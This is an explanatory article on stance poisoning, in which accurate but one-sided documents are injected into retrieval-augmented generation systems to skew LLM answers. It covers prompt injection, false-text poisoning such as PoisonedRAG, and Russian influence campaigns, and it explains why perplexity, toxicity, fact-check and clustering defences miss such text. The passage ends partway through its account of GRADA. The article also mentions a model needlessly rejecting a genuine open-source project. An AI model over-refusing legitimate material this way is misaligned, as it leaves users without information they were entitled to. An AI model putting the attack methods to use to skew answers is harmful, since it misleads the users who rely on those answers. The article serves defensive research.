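# Steering language models with true but one-sided source text

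## What does it mean to steer a model with true but one-sided text?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up documents relevant to a question, and a large language model writes an answer from them. Developers use RAG because a language model on its own has no information newer than its training data and sometimes invents facts. Google's AI Overviews, Bing and Perplexity use RAG, as do chatbots that companies build to answer questions from their own files.

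When a model answers a disputed question from source documents that lean one way, its answer tends to lean with them. An outsider can therefore influence the answer by adding accurate documents that all favour the same side. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, call this stance poisoning: an attacker injects factually correct but highly one-sided documents to change the evidence that reaches the model and thereby skew its answers. Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, study nearly the same thing under that name. A forerunner, BadRAG (2024), was an attack built around special triggers, and one of its modes worked by selecting facts.

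### How the documents reach the answer

A RAG system has three parts. The knowledge base is a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia pages, news articles, crawled web pages or a company's internal files, and often contains millions of texts. The retriever picks a few of these texts for each question. The generator is the language model that writes the answer.

Before anyone asks anything, an encoder (itself a neural network) turns every document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that similar texts lie close together. The encoder that Yang and colleagues used produces 1,024 numbers per document. When a question arrives, the system turns it into an embedding as well and compares it with the documents, usually by cosine similarity:

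sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides by the lengths of the two lists, so that only their direction affects the score. If each list had two numbers instead of 1,024, a question at (3, 4) and a document at (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. A document at (4, −3) would score 0, and the retriever would treat it as unrelated to the question.

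The retriever ranks the documents by this score and keeps only the top few, commonly five, so documents ranked below the cutoff have no influence on the answer. In *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of RAG attacks and defences, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) write the remaining step as y = F(q, R(q, D), P). The answer y depends on the question q, the documents R(q, D) retrieved from the knowledge base D, and a prompt P with standing instructions.

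Neither formula has a term for stance, meaning whether a text supports, opposes or is neutral towards a position. A text in favour of banning cars and a text against it are both about cars, cities and bans, so both can be close to a question on the subject, and the ranking doesn't favour a mix of the two views.

Standing instructions then make the model depend more heavily on the retrieved documents. Yang and colleagues told their generator models to answer in three to five sentences using only those documents, to ground every claim in them, and not to refuse or complain that they were insufficient. Operators have good reason to write such instructions, because grounding reduces fabrication. But as Yang and colleagues point out, the more faithfully a model follows its documents, the more likely its answer is to reflect the balance of those documents.

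Asking a model which of two conflicting texts it will follow is an unreliable way to find out, so anyone studying how documents affect a model's answers has to examine the answers. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), researchers gave models a controversial yes-or-no question with two paragraphs, one for each answer, and recorded which paragraph the reply agreed with. They ran every pair in both orders because order alone is known to bias the result. When they asked the models directly whether a paragraph was persuasive, the responses bore little relation to which paragraphs the models had agreed with.

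### Five documents on a car ban

Suppose someone asks whether cities should ban cars from their centres. The knowledge base holds five relevant documents, A to E, and the retriever returns all of them. Somebody then adds two more documents, F and G. The similarity scores below are invented, but the claims are ordinary and true.

| Document | Main claim | Stance on a ban | Similarity | In the top five before | In the top five after |
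|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Car exhaust contains nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs | For | 0.84 | Yes | Yes |
| B | Some disabled people can reach a city centre only by car | Against | 0.82 | Yes | Yes |
| C | Land now used for parking could hold trees or cycle lanes | For | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |
| D | Restrictions range from all-day bans to closures at set hours | Neutral | 0.78 | Yes | No |
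| E | Plumbers and removal firms cannot carry their loads on a bus | Against | 0.77 | Yes | No |
| F (added) | Road traffic is a major source of noise in cities | For | 0.86 | – | Yes |
| G (added) | A car can kill a pedestrian even at ordinary city speeds | For | 0.83 | – | Yes |

The first set has two documents for a ban, two against and one neutral. A generator that follows it might reply that opinion is divided. It might say that a ban would clean the air and free up land but shut out some disabled visitors and hamper tradespeople, and that milder restrictions exist. The second set has four documents for a ban and one against. The natural reply is then that the case for a ban is strong, since it would bring cleaner air, less noise, safer streets and room for trees, though some disabled visitors would need access.

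Every clause of the second reply rests on an accurate document, so a fact-checker would find nothing to correct in the context. Nobody deleted D or E, which are now sixth and seventh. But the reader can still be misled by inferring something the text never states, that the five documents are a fair sample of what there is to say. The four-to-one split then seems to reflect the balance of the arguments, although it mostly reflects who has been supplying documents.

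The four-to-one split in the example is towards the strong end of what such an attack achieves. Yang and colleagues ran 210 contested questions against knowledge bases in which injected documents made up, on average, 18.9 percent of the stance-bearing documents on a topic. Of the five documents that reached the generator, an average of 1.7 were injected when the attack favoured the position and 1.4 when it opposed it. The table has two injected documents out of five, slightly more than average. Neither replaces a document on its own side, which will often happen in a real knowledge base.

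An even split is not the right answer to every question, either. One of Wu and Saxena's examples asks whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents. The clean answer cites extensive clinical trials and monitoring over millions of doses. The skewed one grants that the vaccine is generally considered safe, then dwells on reports of fatigue and possible long-term side effects. The evidence heavily favors safety, and the answer should reflect that. One-sided documents, even if each is accurate, make the answer worse by moving it away from what is known. The car ban has no settled answer, because people who agree on all the facts may still weigh clean air against access differently, so we can say only that the answer moved and who moved it.

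Stance is also easy to confuse with sentiment, which is how favourable or unfavourable a text's tone is. A furious complaint about exhaust fumes supports the ban despite its negative sentiment, and a cheerful column about driving to the shops opposes it despite its positive sentiment. Yang and colleagues' classifier confused the two when an injected document supported electronic voting machines by attacking online voting, in words such as "condemns" and "disaster". The classifier labelled the document as opposed to the machines. Wu and Saxena use "positive" and "negative" only for the direction of a stance. Stance and sentiment mostly match for consumer products, since praise for a phone is usually a reason to buy it, but they often differ on public questions.

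### Commands, lies and selective truths

The best-known attack on systems that read outside documents is prompt injection, in which an attacker slips a command into the text that the model receives. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) classifies this and related attacks in two ways. An attack is direct if the attacker types to the model, and indirect if the attacker leaves material in a document that the system will later read. It can also work through instructions, which tell the model what to do, or through data, which supply claims that it may treat as true.

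| | Direct: the attacker is the user | Indirect: the attacker wrote a document |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Classic prompt injection: the user orders the model to drop its rules | Indirect prompt injection: a web page contains a command to send money |
| Data | Persuasive prompts: the user wraps a forbidden request in a touching story | Attacks by content: a web page promises lifetime free flights in return for a payment |

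NIST (2025), the American standards institute, draws the first distinction the same way. It defines a direct prompting attack as one in which the attacker is the primary user of the system.

The second distinction is subtler than it looks. Schlichtkrull illustrates it with two sellers who each offer an airline ticket for £100. One adds an instruction that the agent should ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. The other adds the information that buyers will get 90 percent of their money back after three days, and there is nothing wrong with that unless the seller is lying.

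Stance poisoning belongs in the bottom right-hand cell of the table, though it is a borderline case. Schlichtkrull lists omitted details and biased viewpoints among the attacker's means. But he also writes that the key to such attacks is to make the agent believe something false, and his remedy is automated fact-checking. The refund promise fits that description, but Documents F and G do not, at least not in any sentence that a fact-checker could look up.

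True but one-sided text doesn't fit neatly into other classifications either. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, Google DeepMind researchers separate hidden commands from content that distorts an agent's reasoning, which is also Schlichtkrull's second distinction. However, their second group relies on emotionally charged or authoritative-sounding language, and a one-sided document doesn't need either. Tran and colleagues sort attacks on RAG by whether they target accuracy, fairness or privacy. They define accuracy attacks as those that produce incorrect or harmful output, and fairness attacks as those that produce disparities between demographic groups. An answer about car bans that is slanted but correct in every detail fits neither definition.

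The most similar method is poisoning with false text, and *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard example. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, such as "Tim Cook" for "Who runs OpenAI?", and adds texts that assert the answer to the system's knowledge base. The researchers tested 100 questions from each of three public collections, whose knowledge bases held between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts, and injected five texts per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the generator, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97, 99 and 91 percent of the questions in the three collections. The paper's abstract gives 90 percent, and Yang and colleagues cite the result as 90 to 97 percent.

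These figures are so high partly because of how the experiment was set up. The attacker injected five texts and the retriever returned five. In the same tests, between 89 and 100 percent of the retrieved texts were the attacker's, so the generator had almost no other text to draw on. The result shows that models of that time, including PaLM 2 and GPT-4, would give plainly wrong answers when the retrieved texts agreed on them. It does not show how they would answer when given both false and true documents, and the percentages cannot be assumed to hold for current models without testing.

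Zou and colleagues also confined the main test to closed questions with a specific factual answer, because success is then easy to count by checking whether the reply contains, for example, "Tim Cook". Success can't be counted this way for the car ban, since a reply can shift from divided to favourable without containing any particular string or being wrong. False text can also be detected by checking it against a reliable source. One reliable source on who runs OpenAI exposes the forgery, while a reliable source on traffic noise would only confirm document F.

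The concern here is with documents that a system reads when it answers. A model's sentiment towards a person or topic can also be steered earlier, through its training data. NIST notes that poisoned training examples may change a model's behaviour on chosen queries.

### Where advocacy ends and attack begins

It is not obvious why steering a model with one-sided text should be called an attack if every sentence is true. People publish accurate but one-sided text every day, many of them for a living.

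Wu and Saxena object to the act of shifting what the system retrieves, and define the threat as "the covert, unauthorized redistribution of retrieved stances by an external adversary". They compare the average stance of the retrieved passages with and without the injected ones, so the baseline is whatever the system would have retrieved without interference. This definition is convenient because it doesn't require agreement on what a neutral answer would be, and on most contested questions there is no such agreement.

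Oddly, this definition also counts secretly correcting a biased knowledge base as an attack. Suppose the knowledge base holds four documents against the car ban and one in favour, and someone secretly adds texts until the retriever returns a fair mixture. Wu and Saxena accept that this is an attack, since on their view the direction of the shift makes no difference. That is hard to defend as an account of harm, but it is reasonable as an account of security, because the operator has lost control over what the system retrieves and the next intruder may want to shift the results in a different direction.

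Suppose a campaign group for car-free cities publishes thirty accurate but one-sided pages on a website under its own name. A crawler copies them into a knowledge base, and the retrieved documents on car bans shift from two-two-one to four-one. This affects the answer exactly as the injected documents F and G did. It is still advocacy, because the group hides nothing and visitors who see its name at the top of the page know how to read it. If the group posted the same pages under thirty names, as though unconnected residents had written them, it would be an attack. The text about cars would be unchanged, but the group would be deceiving readers about who is speaking and how many speakers there are.

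A group that signs its pages but writes them mainly so that AI systems will retrieve them is harder to classify. Wu and Saxena do not settle whether "covert" refers to a hidden author or a hidden purpose. Including hidden purposes would make much ordinary search marketing an attack, so limiting the term to hidden authors seems more workable.

Even in the clear case, the signature may not reach the reader. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the generator received only the body of each document, without its title. A pipeline built this way removes the signature that made the campaign group's website honest, so the person who reads the answer gets the group's arguments with no way to discount them. That person is no better informed than the victim of a deliberate attack, even though no attack has taken place.

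The company that publishes only its good reviews tests a different part of the definition. The reviews are real and the page carries the company's name, but the company conceals the complaints. If an outside shopping assistant happens to retrieve the page, this is ordinary advertising, and whether it is also deceptive depends on whether the company presents the selection as complete. If the company plants the same reviews on supposedly independent sites to crowd out the complaints, it is covertly changing what other people's systems retrieve, without their permission, and the definition fully applies. If the company loads the reviews into its own chatbot, a customer who asks whether the product is good may be misled just as badly, but this is not stance poisoning because the operator chose the documents and there is no external adversary.

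The reviews are word for word the same in all three cases, so a filter that examines only a document's text cannot distinguish the cases.

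## Why would an attacker use real material instead of fabricated text?

An attacker has four reasons to use real material, even though inventing evidence should be easier than finding true facts that help. Language models may resist text that is abusive or plainly false, accurate claims survive a fact-check, contested questions have sound arguments on either side, and a publisher who has told no lies can deny any bad intent. The evidence for these reasons is uneven, and documented campaigns outside the laboratory still rely mainly on false claims.

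### Selective-Fact as an Attack

Xue, Zheng and colleagues first named the strategy in *BadRAG* (2024), calling it Selective-Fact as an Attack because it used news coverage that was biased but factual. It was one of their methods for making a RAG system answer unfavourably when a question touched on a chosen subject, such as Donald Trump, and normally otherwise. They scored the answers by sentiment, so their results concern tone rather than stance.

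The researchers argued that an aligned model, one trained to avoid harmful output, tends to disregard passages fabricated to be hostile. They thought it was less likely to disregard passages from real coverage, whose facts probably also appeared in its training data. Their results were consistent with this. GPT-4's share of negative answers about Trump rose from under 1 percent to 72 percent when the knowledge base contained the selected real passages, but was about 4 percent when it contained passages written simply to be negative. Answers from Claude 3 Opus and LLaMA-2-7b-chat also became sharply more negative with the selected passages. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect today.

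"Real material" in this research mostly means accurate claims in new wording. Xue and colleagues started from existing articles by outlets such as CNN and Fox, but they filtered the articles, cut them down to short extracts and added machine-generated text so that they would be retrieved. Wu and Saxena had a language model write every injected passage from scratch, with instructions to stay accurate. Neither experiment tested news articles as published.

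The gap between 4 and 72 percent is also weaker evidence than it looks that the selected passages worked because they were true. Xue and colleagues attribute the negative passages' failure to GPT-4's ability to detect offensive text, which depends on tone. They did not test calm, well-written lies, which might have worked as well as the selected facts. Results also varied widely by subject, with the selected passages producing negative answers to 79 percent of GPT-4's questions about TikTok but only 30 percent of those about Chinese people. Xue and colleagues suspect that models are harder to sway on race because their training data contains far more discussion of it.

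### Calm lies

Only some models resist calmly stated falsehoods. The PoisonedRAG experiments showed that older models repeated plain falsehoods when nearly all the retrieved texts agreed on them. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test on thirteen newer models. They took 44 requests for advice on health, finance, law and consumer technology, replaced one to three of the top ten search results with fabricated pages promoting a particular brand, and checked whether the model recommended that brand.

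Fabricated text never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded in 0.8 percent of cases against GPT-5.4-mini and 31.4 percent against Gemini 3 Flash, with the other ten models in between. The kind of fabrication mattered as much as the model. Commands hidden in a page succeeded in 0.3 percent of cases on average. When three invented pages seemed to come from independent sources and all favoured the promoted brand, the average was about 25 percent, and the rate for Gemini 3 Flash was 73 percent. Developers seem to have trained models much more thoroughly to distrust commands in a web page than to distrust its claims.

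Even the perfect score should be interpreted cautiously, because a model can avoid false recommendations by being suspicious of everything. In a side test, Chen and colleagues asked about add-on software for AI agents without planting anything in the results, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a genuine open-source project, in eight cases out of ten. Such a model might also reject an accurate but one-sided page. Chen and colleagues found that fabricated pages often fail, but they did not compare them with accurate ones, so it remains unclear whether accurate pages would have succeeded.

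False claims work best on subjects nobody else has written about. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers posted about an invented concept on websites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, while most of the other topics the researchers tried did not appear. Nobody else had written about the concept, so no retrieved document could contradict it, and an invented brand would have the same advantage. On a widely covered subject such as car bans, a false claim would appear alongside documents that disprove it, so an attacker has more reason to stay accurate.

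### Surviving a fact-check

Accurate claims should also survive fact-checking, and the one direct measurement supports this. Wu and Saxena ran their passages sentence by sentence through WikiCheck, an automated fact-checker. It reached no verdict on roughly 70 percent of the sentences in both injected and ordinary passages. Among the rest, it supported 73 to 79 percent of the sentences in the injected passages, depending on which side they took, and 63 percent in the ordinary ones.

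So the attacker's text looked slightly more trustworthy than the text it replaced. But the checker still marked more than a fifth of the verifiable injected sentences as false. Wu and Saxena attribute this to the tool, which makes mistakes and judges each sentence without its context. That is plausible, since the ordinary passages scored even worse. If they are right, though, the main evidence that the injected passages are accurate is the instructions given to the model that wrote them.

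Accurate text can get past a filter that looks for false claims, but a filter that rates publishers may still exclude it. *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian 'Infection'* (2025) describes a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, of two of its own products used together: a catalogue of known false claims and a set of reliability ratings for 35,000 publishers. On 30 prompts about false claims from Russian influence operations, the ten leading chatbots repeated the claim 20 percent of the time, and a model with both products attached never did. NewsGuard sells these products, and the test used exactly the type of claim that its catalogue records. An accurate one-sided article would match nothing in such a catalogue. The ratings could still exclude it if it appeared on a site that NewsGuard already distrusted, so the attacker would also need a site with a good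 reputation.

### Why the question has to be open

An attacker who uses only true material needs some that supports the answer they want. There is plenty on both sides of the car ban, but no accurate document supports "Tim Cook" as the answer to "Who runs OpenAI?" Leaving out some of the accurate documents would only reduce the number that give the correct answer.

Many questions fall in between, such as the safety of the HPV vaccine, where an attacker can collect real reports of side effects. Selection can mislead even about a plain matter of fact when the evidence is statistical. If ten trials tested a drug and two found a benefit, an attacker can supply accurate summaries of only those two, from which a reader would naturally but wrongly conclude that the drug works.

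Wu and Saxena's experiments give a rough measure of this dependence. They calculated what share of their injected passages were closer to the question than the ordinary passages and also leaned in the intended direction. They used three sets of questions. WIKI-BALANCE contains 452 controversial questions. HotpotQA contains factual questions, some of which they had a model reword to make them more open. For instance, "Were Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood of the same nationality?" became a question about how the two directors' backgrounds shaped their films. The third set comes from Reddit dialogues, in which the system has to write the next reply.

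| Question set | Relevant and slanted | Relevant but not slanted | Slanted but not relevant enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIKI-BALANCE | 86–88% | About 2% | 10–12% |
| HotpotQA | 72–76% | 20–24% | About 4% |
| Reddit dialogues | 44–50% | 29–37% | 12–16% |

The two numbers in each range are for the two directions of slant, and the few remaining passages met neither condition. The injected passages were relevant more often on HotpotQA than on the controversial questions, but they lacked slant. Wu and Saxena explain that a writer cannot take a markedly different position on a question that is nearly closed. The Reddit results are harder to interpret because passages there also failed more often on relevance, and the dialogues differ from the other sets in more than openness. The table counts passages rather than answers, so it shows how often an attacker could produce suitable material but not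 how often the material worked.

This limit on the attacker does little to help the defender. Wu and Saxena point out that contested questions have no correct answer for a fact-checker to enforce. Answers are therefore hardest for an operator to check on the questions where an attacker can find the most true material to use.

Many propagandists cannot use this strategy because the claims they want to spread are false. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports on tests by the Global Disinformation Index, a group that monitors false news. One test question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. Russia had not, so no selection of accurate reports could have led a chatbot to say so. Russian state media had to supply the false claim, and Mistral Large, a French model, repeated it as fact in some of its eight replies.

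### Deniability

The last proposed reason is that accurate, one-sided articles look like ordinary campaigning, whereas a website full of fabrications gives investigators proof of bad faith. A platform that removed the accurate articles would be suppressing true statements and could expect complaints. This reason is the hardest to test, and no experiment has tested it.

An operator can get deniability with false stories too, by hiding where they came from. The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, describes how false Russian stories pass through less careful Western outlets until nobody can see where they started, and a chatbot may then summarise them as something that several sources agree on.

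Accuracy also does little to help an attacker once the hidden sponsor comes to light. Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* describes one such case, which OpenAI exposed and named Dark Clark. People in Russia ran a research centre on relations between India and Latin America under a false name. They paid real researchers, who did not know whom they were working for. The centre published more than 60 articles, many of them containing original research. The deception was about who was paying, and once OpenAI revealed that, the quality of the research was no defence. The same operation also planted fabricated stories in the Latin American and Polish press, so its managers evidently saw no need to choose between real and fabricated material.

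### Campaigns outside the laboratory

The best-known attempt to reach chatbots is the Pravda network, a Russian operation of more than 200 websites that earlier investigators called Portal Kombat. NewsGuard estimates that it publishes 3.6 million articles a year and spreads 207 false claims, averaging about 18,000 articles per claim. Hardly anyone reads the articles. According to Riddle, a site that covers Russian affairs, the American Sunlight Project found that almost none of the content is original and concluded that the network exists mainly to feed AI systems. The network does use existing material, which it copies from pro-government blogs and media, but that material includes false stories.

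Not everything the network publishes is invented. A journalist at the German broadcaster NDR analysed its German edition, which had put out more than 800,000 articles in three years. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that she found complete fabrications and fake photographs alongside articles that showed Russia in a good light or Germany in decline. Some articles in the second group may be accurate but one-sided. Nobody has separated their effect on chatbots from that of the fabrications.

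How often the Pravda network gets into chatbot answers depends heavily on what investigators ask. NewsGuard asked about specific false claims, where the network has the least competition, and found that a fifth of replies repeated them. In NDR's test, chatbots cited the network in two of 30 queries. The largest study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, analysed 18,263 answers about the Latvian parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search tool and Google's AI Overviews. The network accounted for 1 percent of the citations of sources that hostile states own or influence.

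When chatbots do cite Kremlin-linked sites, the reason may be that Russia has deliberately groomed the models or that reliable outlets have published nothing on the subject. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) favoured the second explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, after a small study found little evidence of grooming. GDI's results show that the two can go together, because a gap in coverage explains why a chatbot finds a claim, but someone still has to publish it. GDI asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets ignore, and both models repeated contested or false claims in about 70 percent of their answers. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48 percent of those cases and Claude in 28 percent.

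The Foundation to Battle Injustice (r-FBI), an EU-sanctioned front organisation created by Yevgeny Prigozhin, also spreads false claims. The think tank Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models. About one in six supported the foundation's claims and 52 percent rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). In one example from Euronews (2026), Mistral Small 3.2 backed a story about President Zelenskyy's supposed cryptocurrency mining and cited an r-FBI investigation as evidence.

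The material that comes closest to selected truths was published openly. In the Latvian study, 34.6 percent of the answers in Russian cited at least one hostile-state source, against 9.8 percent in English and 4 percent in Latvian. Most of these sources were official Russian institutions and state media that publish under their own names, and the answers were generally factual. The rate did not rise before the election, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute it mainly to how the assistants retrieve documents rather than to coordinated interference. FDD (2026), an American think tank, found state-aligned media in 57 percent of the answers to its questions about three international conflicts, and it similarly points to how much these outlets publish and how easy they are to access.

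None of this is stance poisoning, since the publishers do not hide who they are. But Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* reports, from the full Latvian study, that only 42 of the 773 answers that drew on selected Russian state outlets named the outlet in the text. A citation count does not measure whether the answers favored Russia, and the study did not establish that the answers changed any voter's mind.

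Companies are open about wanting to influence AI answers. They call the work generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, and Euronews describes a rapidly growing industry around it. *ChatGPT Ads And GEO* (Campbell, 2026) reports that OpenAI has joined a firm called Go Fish Digital in explaining to marketers how advertisements in ChatGPT differ from a brand's unpaid visibility. A company that fills its own website with favourable facts to influence AI answers is advertising, like one that publishes only its good reviews. In politics, the former CIA officer Vinci asserts in *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation* that politicians are already manipulating content to change what AI systems tell people about them, but he names no case.

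None of these investigations confirms a covert campaign that moved AI answers with accurate, one-sided documents. Dark Clark had a concealed sponsor and used genuine research, but Lautman's account does not mention chatbots as its target. Chatbots draw on Russian state outlets, which do not hide their state backing. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no such campaign exists, because investigators have looked for false or contested claims. NewsGuard starts from a list of false claims, and GDI built its questions from stories it already knew to be false or contested, so a campaign that published only true statements would not appear in either set.

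## What do content filters look for, and why do they miss one-sided text?

Content filters look for faults in a text, such as garbled wording, abuse, hidden commands or false claims. Some also look for unusual relationships between a text and other texts. An accurate one-sided document usually shows none of these signs. Researchers designed most of the filters to stop attacks that aim to produce a definite wrong answer, such as "Tim Cook" for "Who runs OpenAI?", and tested them on questions of that kind.

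Tran and colleagues sort defences by whether they act when the system retrieves documents, reranks them or writes the answer, or afterwards, when somebody traces a bad answer to its source. Tracing depends on somebody noticing that an answer is bad, and users have little reason to complain about a slanted answer with no errors.

### Fluency, tone and hidden commands

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The model reads the text one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be part of a word) and assigns a probability to the word that comes next. For a text of N words:

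perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

If the model gave every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as if it were choosing among twenty equally likely words each time. Ordinary prose scores low, and random characters score very high. A perplexity filter removes texts above some threshold, on the assumption that an attacker's text reads unnaturally. This catches crude text, including the gibberish that some automated attacks produce.

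The assumption fails when the attacker's text is ordinary prose. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, found that the perplexity of clean and malicious texts overlapped considerably, although an earlier study had reported a marked difference. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, cite results from the original PoisonedRAG tests. In those tests, the filter rated a random poisoned text as more suspicious than a random clean one 25% of the time on one collection and 12% on another, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A language model had written the poisoned texts, and they were usually more fluent than the genuine ones.

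An operator could reverse the filter and remove unusually predictable text, but this would probably remove a lot of well-edited writing too. Either way, predictability is unrelated to stance. In the car-ban example, document F's claim that "road traffic is a major source of noise in cities" is a predictable sentence, and so is the opposing claim that removal firms cannot carry their loads on a bus.

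Toxicity and moderation classifiers respond to tone and subject. Developers train them on labelled examples of insults, threats, hatred or obscenity. The classifier scores each new text in each category, and the system blocks anything above a threshold. These classifiers catch enough abusive text to be useful, but they can miss harmful text that doesn't sound harmful, such as documents F and G. Lowering the threshold would not help, since it would remove angry documents on both sides of the question. If the attacker's documents were calm and some of the genuine ones were angry, a stricter filter would increase the attacker's share of the remaining text.

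Moderation systems can block answers as well as documents. Yang and colleagues left blocked answers out of their stance measurements because counting them as neutral could have made a system appear more balanced when it was only answering less often.

Detectors of hidden instructions look for text meant to take control of the model. In known-answer detection, the defender gives the model the suspect text along with a small task whose answer is known. If the model doesn't give the expected answer, the text has probably diverted it. Other detectors examine attention, the weights that determine how much each word influences the model's output, because a planted trigger can draw an unusually large share of attention to a few words.

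Wu and Saxena argue that neither method applies to accurate text that contains no command or trigger. They did not run the detectors, but their argument is hard to dispute. Document G states that a car can kill a pedestrian at ordinary city speeds, and it contains no instructions for the model. The model follows only the operator's instruction to answer from the documents.

### Checking claims one at a time

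A fact-checker splits a document into claims, looks for evidence for each in a trusted source, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. This method assumes that a harmful document contains at least one false claim. It works well for catching a page with a false claim such as "Tim Cook runs OpenAI".

Wu and Saxena used the fact-checker WikiCheck, which relies on Wikipedia as its trusted source. The table gives its results separately for positive and negative slant.

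| | Ordinary passages | Injected, positive | Injected, negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with too little information to check | 71% | 69% | 68% |
| Supported, as a share of checkable sentences | 63% | 73% | 79% |
| Supported, per 100 sentences of any kind | 18 | 23 | 25 |
| Refuted, per 100 sentences of any kind | 11 | 8 | 7 |

The last two rows are approximate and come from multiplying the first two. If an operator used WikiCheck to filter out passages with many refuted sentences, the filter would remove more ordinary passages than injected ones, because it would find about 11 refuted sentences per hundred in the ordinary text and seven or eight in the attacker's.

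According to Wu and Saxena, many of the sentences that WikiCheck could not check are definitions or descriptions, and others make sense only in context. A sentence such as "Deliveries there fell in the first year" may be accurate, but a tool cannot check it without the surrounding text that identifies the city.

The checker's own errors limit what the test can show. If the ordinary passages were entirely accurate, WikiCheck would have been wrong about 37 percent of the sentences on which it reached a verdict. The ordinary passages in the researchers' main question set are real Wikipedia pages, so if the test drew on that set, WikiCheck disputed more than a third of the checkable sentences in text from its own reference work. A tool with that error rate cannot establish that the injected passages were true. Their higher score also does not mean that they were more truthful than the ordinary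 ones. Wu and Saxena suggest that language models tend to use facts that a checker can easily corroborate, so the injected passages may have contained more familiar claims. The test does show that this checker could not separate the two kinds of text.

Yang and colleagues provide better evidence that accurate one-sided text would pass even a good fact-checker, because people checked the documents. Two annotators examined 252 of the 588 injected documents, three for each side of each of the 42 topics. Reviewers then looked again at documents that an annotator had flagged and settled any disagreements. The final verdict was that all 252 documents contained verifiable claims, that the supplied sources supported those claims, and that each document clearly took its intended side. A fact-checker that agreed with the reviewers would have let every sampled document through. Yang and colleagues observe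 that checking individual claims cannot establish whether the retrieved documents represent the competing positions adequately.

Fact-checking the final answer may help more when the question has a settled answer. A checker could compare the overall impression of the HPV vaccine answer with the medical evidence and flag the answer for giving too much weight to reports of fatigue. It would have to judge emphasis, because such reports do exist. The car ban question has no agreed emphasis to compare the answer with.

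### Comparing the documents with each other

The defences TrustRAG, GRADA and RobustRAG assess the retrieved documents together, which seems closer to addressing the problem. However, they compare the documents' wording, meaning or answers and do not try to balance their stances.

TrustRAG first sorts the embeddings of the retrieved documents into two groups with K-means, a standard method that puts each embedding in the group whose average is nearest. It then flags a group as suspicious if its embeddings are unusually close together, because attackers often produce several texts for the same question by the same process, which makes the texts similar. A measure of word overlap helps it avoid discarding clean documents that were grouped with a poisoned one. According to Zhou and colleagues, the warning sign at this stage is that documents are too close together, although Yang and colleagues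 describe it as a search for documents that stray from the main groups.

In a second stage, the model generates information about the question from its training and compares it with the remaining documents. It looks for information that these sources agree on, discards documents that conflict with that information, and answers from whichever source seems more reliable.

Both stages work well on false text. Zhou and colleagues tested a small Llama model on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. With 40 percent of the retrieved texts poisoned, the undefended system gave the attacker's answer to 93 percent of the questions. The first stage alone reduced this to 2 percent. With 20 percent poisoned, only one text was false, so the first stage had no cluster to find and reduced the rate only from 73 to 50 percent. Adding the second stage reduced it to 9 percent.

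Documents F and G would probably not trigger either stage. One is about noise and the other about collisions, so they should be no closer to each other than A and C are. Both would also match the model's own knowledge. TrustRAG might still help, because when the model writes out its own information about car bans, it will probably mention tradespeople and disabled visitors, which could restore some of the missing case. But the method is designed to find agreement and remove conflict, and a fair answer about a car ban has to preserve the conflict. Zhou and colleagues used questions with one correct answer, so their results do not show which effect would be stronger.

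GRADA relies on nearly the opposite sign. Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, observed that a typical poisoned text closely resembles the question but has little in common with the genuine documents. Their system retrieves ten documents instead of five and gives every pair a link. In the most effective version, the weight of the link is

w(i, j) = max( sim(i, j) − α × [sim(i, q) + sim(j, q)], 0 )

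where q is the question and α sets a penalty for resembling the question too closely. Each document then repeatedly passes part of its score to the documents it is linked to, in proportion to the weights. This is the idea behind PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages by the links between them. Documents with strong links to other well-linked documents rise, isolated ones sink, and the generator receives the top five.

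Suppose α is 0.2. Document F had a similarity of 0.86 to the question and document A had 0.84, so the penalty for the pair is 0.2 × (0.86 + 0.84), or 0.34. If F and A have a similarity of 0.70 to each other, which is plausible for two short texts on the harm done by city traffic, their link has a weight of 0.70 − 0.34, or 0.36. A forged text that matched the question as well as F did but had a similarity of only 0.30 to A would have no link to A, because 0.30 − 0.34 is below zero.

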